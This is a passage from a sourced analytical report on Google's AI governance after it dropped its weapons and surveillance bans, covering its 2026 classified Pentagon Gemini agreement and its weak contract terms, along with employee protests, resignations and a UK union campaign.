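In 2022 Google moved the review team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, calling this a sign that its governance had matured. By 2023 the team was reviewing every generative AI project, paying particular attention to areas such as government work and surveillance. But in early 2024 Jen Gennai, who had founded and led the team, suddenly left that role, according to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Google transferred 90% of the team to its trust and safety division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

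Google decided to move a separate team of about 90 AI responsibility staff from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). This brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google were concerned that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

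### Reviews after February 2025

By the time Google dropped the bans, it had rebuilt much of the process around product launches. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes separate risk assessments for a model and for each product that uses it. In February 2025 Google set out a system in which models and applications had to meet launch requirements. Executives with expertise in responsible AI examined the test results and remaining risks before deciding on a launch, and Google continued monitoring afterward.

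According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications go through central expert reviews and several more specialised forums. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council does not approve individual projects.

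This system can catch dangerous features of a model. Google tests its most advanced models for risks such as offensive hacking, harm to children and the ability to copy themselves, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Such tests reveal little about what a particular customer will do. In 2018 Google said explicitly that its reviews covered deals, but the forums it described in 2026 cover launches of models and applications. If the Pentagon wants a model that is already on sale, there may be no new launch to review.

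### The drone-swarm contest

Google still reviewed some military work on ethical grounds. In early 2026 it was taking part in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop software that would convert spoken commands into digital instructions for coordinating swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February Google told the government it would not continue.

Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of resources. But internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* in Tom's Hardware. The sequence suggests the review led Google to leave, though a shortage of staff could have contributed.

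The episode is good evidence that Google would still refuse some military work after it removed the bans. It also gives some support to Hassabis's preference for judging each case individually. The 2018 weapons clause might not have settled this case, since it would have applied only if the drones' main purpose was to injure people.

Still, a fixed ban could have prompted the question before Google entered the contest. Without one, Google could reach the opposite decision about a similar project next year and would not have to explain the change. Because it publicly blamed a lack of resources, it did not set a precedent that outsiders could hold it to.

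The work Google refused was also custom, meaning its engineers would have built software for a specific military task. In April 2026 the company agreed to supply Gemini, its existing general-use product, on the Pentagon's classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

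## Military contracts after the revision and the staff response

The first step toward the April agreement came in July 2025, five months after Google dropped the four bans, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. Outsiders knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

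### The 2025 prototypes and Gemini's spread

The Pentagon wanted prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics to warfighting. Google also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how US adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on "responsible AI". In return it could receive briefings on military missions and threats. All four companies would forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessments would serve the public better.

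Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers are better evidence of close cooperation than of those uses. They list "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas where the Pentagon hoped to refine the models, but the government blacked out the products it later added to the order. Still, building prototypes for a military customer is much closer to custom work than to selling a finished product.

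Meanwhile Gemini spread through the Pentagon's unclassified systems. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its staff a Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for a workforce of three million (The Next Web, *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*). Google lost its early lead on the portal on 31 August, when the Pentagon announced that it was adding two rivals (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

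### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services.

A federal judge overturned that decision in August, but Anthropic did not get its old position back. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon was still preparing in September to move its remaining classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. When Google made its choice in April, it knew about the penalty, but the court had not yet ruled.

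Some Pentagon officials had doubts about Google too. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that they were reluctant to rely on a company that had dropped Project Maven after a staff protest, and worried that it could withdraw again even if it agreed to broad use of its AI. Google employees had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the officials' concern. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it was a priority not to depend on a single vendor, according to Tom's Hardware. Having several suppliers would limit the damage if one left.

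### What is known about the April agreement

The full terms are secret, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes. The technology publication The Information reported the main terms on 28 April, citing a person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from this one anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that a source also confirmed "all lawful use", although this could have been the same person.

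Google has confirmed that the agreement exists. A spokesperson called it an extension of a contract from November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the Pentagon confirmed deals with Google and six other companies and said the deals would help make the US military "an AI-first fighting force", as quoted in Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026). The other reported terms, which cover weapons and surveillance, Google's lack of a veto and its safety settings, come from The Information's reporting. The terms on weapons and surveillance are more credible because Google's spokespeople have used similar words about them.

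### The four main terms

The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", so the main limit is US law, which leaves a good deal of room. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts as saying that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. At the end of April, Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios.

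In the agreement, Google and the Pentagon also state that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the US or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the full wording. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not" carries no legal weight. If the Pentagon used Gemini in one of these ways, Google would have reason to object but could not claim a breach of contract.

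The exception for human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not require a person to be involved between identifying a target and the order to fire. The wording could even be read as allowing mass surveillance of Americans if somebody oversees it. The reported terms also don't guarantee human operators any time to think. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least a few seconds, because otherwise operators may simply approve whatever the machine proposes.

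Under the clause, Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. A supplier of ordinary office software would hardly expect such a right either, but here the clause removes any doubt about the sentence before it, since Google cannot use its views on weapons or surveillance to block a lawful operation.

Finally, when the government asks, Google must help adjust the safety settings and filters that make Gemini refuse some requests. In Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Google would therefore have to help remove safeguards even against lawful uses that the same contract describes as unwanted.

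The contract requires Google to adjust the settings and gives it no veto, and the sentence about weapons and surveillance appears to bind nobody. Google would also struggle to notice misuse, because it cannot see what the military asks Gemini on a classified network. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, meaning its programs send requests to the model. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who later resigned, thought this was misleading. He guessed that Google would install servers inside the military's closed network, so requests would never reach the company.

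### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI signed its classified agreement in late February. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google promised to change its own on request. Bullock also found some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance in OpenAI's published terms, but could not find one in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

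They are probably right, but the comparison is between leaked material and the part of its contract that OpenAI chose to publish. Bullock warned that other parts may undermine OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI's amended contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in Google's papers, but it was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network agreement, so the section's absence from the earlier contract papers means little.

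Anthropic wanted prohibitions that the Pentagon would have to obey, whereas Google accepted a nonbinding statement about the same two subjects.

### Whether the 2018 bans would have stopped the agreement

The 2018 weapons ban might not have stopped Google from signing the April agreement, because Gemini is a general-purpose technology that also writes emails and summarises reports, and its principal purpose is not to injure people. The ban would have mattered more after the signing, since it also applied to how a tool was mainly used. If the military came to use Gemini mainly to choose targets, the ban could have obliged Google to stop. The April agreement gives Google no comparable reason to stop and little chance of learning that Gemini was being used this way.

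The new sentence is also much narrower than the old ban because it covers only autonomous weapons. If an officer uses Gemini to pick out a building and then orders a strike, the sentence does not apply, even though the software may have directly facilitated an injury.

The surveillance ban would have been a bigger obstacle. It applied wherever the people being watched lived, whereas the April sentence covers only domestic mass surveillance and does not protect foreigners. The old principles ruled out a programme that US law allows but international norms forbid, while under the new contract it counts as a lawful government purpose. Google could have kept the ban and still sold Gemini to the Pentagon for many other tasks, but it could not honestly have promised to allow every lawful use.

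### Google's defence

According to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026), Kent Walker, by then Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract on 28 April and addressed employees' concerns. In a memo to staff, which was probably Walker's reply, Google said it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company's internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and that many colleagues still did not know about it.

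A spokesperson said publicly that Google remained committed to the "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This statement is a weaker defence because it describes Google's own position, which the contract does not oblige the Pentagon to follow.

Google could have made better arguments. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would not have kept advanced AI out of classified networks, and the treatment of Anthropic showed that refusing could hurt a company. The same Google DeepMind researcher acknowledged that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on something like a drone. He was more concerned that the contract would set a precedent that made tighter terms harder to win for later systems. That concern is reasonable, since the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for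 its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget.

### DeepMind's own commitments

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it accepted a condition that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. Gemini comes from the same laboratory, and its use on the Pentagon's classified networks is plainly military. Google no longer follows the condition, whatever legal force it once had.

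In 2018 DeepMind also signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. The signatories promised not to take part in, or support, developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed it personally, as did Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist.

It is harder to say whether the signatories have broken this pledge. Supplying a general model is not the same as supporting an autonomous weapon, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon has put Gemini in one. Turner replied that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility," arguing that Google was supplying its best AI to a military that wanted such weapons, after giving up its ability to restrict how the military used it. The signatories could at least explain why they think the contract is compatible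 with their promise, especially given the weak wording on autonomous weapons.

### The letter, the proposal and the resignations

Staff had begun objecting two months before the agreement. In late February, while Anthropic faced the Pentagon's ultimatum, more than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's limits. About 250 people in Google's AI and research units signed a separate petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. On 9 March, Dean, Turner and other employees signed the court brief supporting Anthropic.

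Turner then wrote a 25-page framework with contract language for management to propose to the Pentagon. The language would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, including two people from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay each by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose that it had done so.

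Hassabis received the framework on 1 April and told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they passed him to their own staff, who told him to expect to wait months, and Google signed before anyone had finished evaluating it. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argued that Google could then have declined to sign and that a second large company's refusal might have encouraged others.

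On 27 April employees sent Sundar Pichai an open letter asking him to "reject any classified workloads". They argued that Google could not know how the military used its technology on secret networks. More than 580 people had signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. News of the agreement broke within a day. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to one researcher, compared with roughly 4,000 for the Maven letter.

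The letter demanded a ban on all classified contracts, which was simple to check but very broad, since plenty of secret work harms nobody. Turner thought this was the wrong limit but better than having none, and he signed the letter.

Turner left in June. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported his decision on 12 June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, left in October. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she also objected to Google's contract with Israel and wrote to colleagues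 that she no longer believed their technology would "have a net positive impact on society".

Dean had also left Google by early August. Turner, who had urged him to use his influence against the deal, welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the Pentagon. There are therefore three known protest resignations, compared with about a dozen over Maven, though others may have left quietly.

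### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

Current and former employees said that layoffs and the rising cost of AI had weakened their position. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network where word of Maven had spread. Google never announced the Pentagon agreement internally, so organisers had to tell colleagues about it before they could recruit them.

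For Maven, Google's engineers were adapting software for one military customer, so a few refusals could hold it up. But Gemini already exists, and staff who want to withhold their labour from the Pentagon may have to stop improving a product that hundreds of millions of people use. If Google had withdrawn in April, it would also have risked a government penalty that nobody had threatened in 2018.

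Staff still have some power. Google DeepMind competes hard for a small number of researchers, and losing a few of them could hurt it more than a long petition would. Liguori published her employment contract, which barred staff from ever disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses.

### The union campaign

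In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. Only union members voted, not all of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions hoped to represent (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The members wanted Google to restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

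Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (20 May 2026). The talks were limited to 20 working days unless both sides extended them. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

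On 2 November Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, days after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. Prospect hopes to gain a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Prospect's published aims do not include military contracts.

As of 1 December, Google DeepMind staff were still waiting to vote on recognition. If more of them voted yes than no, the unions would represent about 1,200 people. But employees told Steinhorn that management's lawyers now argue that bargaining covers subjects such as hours and holiday pay, not which contracts staff should work on. In May, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff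 move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). If the lawyers' argument prevails, the unions could win the vote and still have no formal right to negotiate over the Pentagon agreement.
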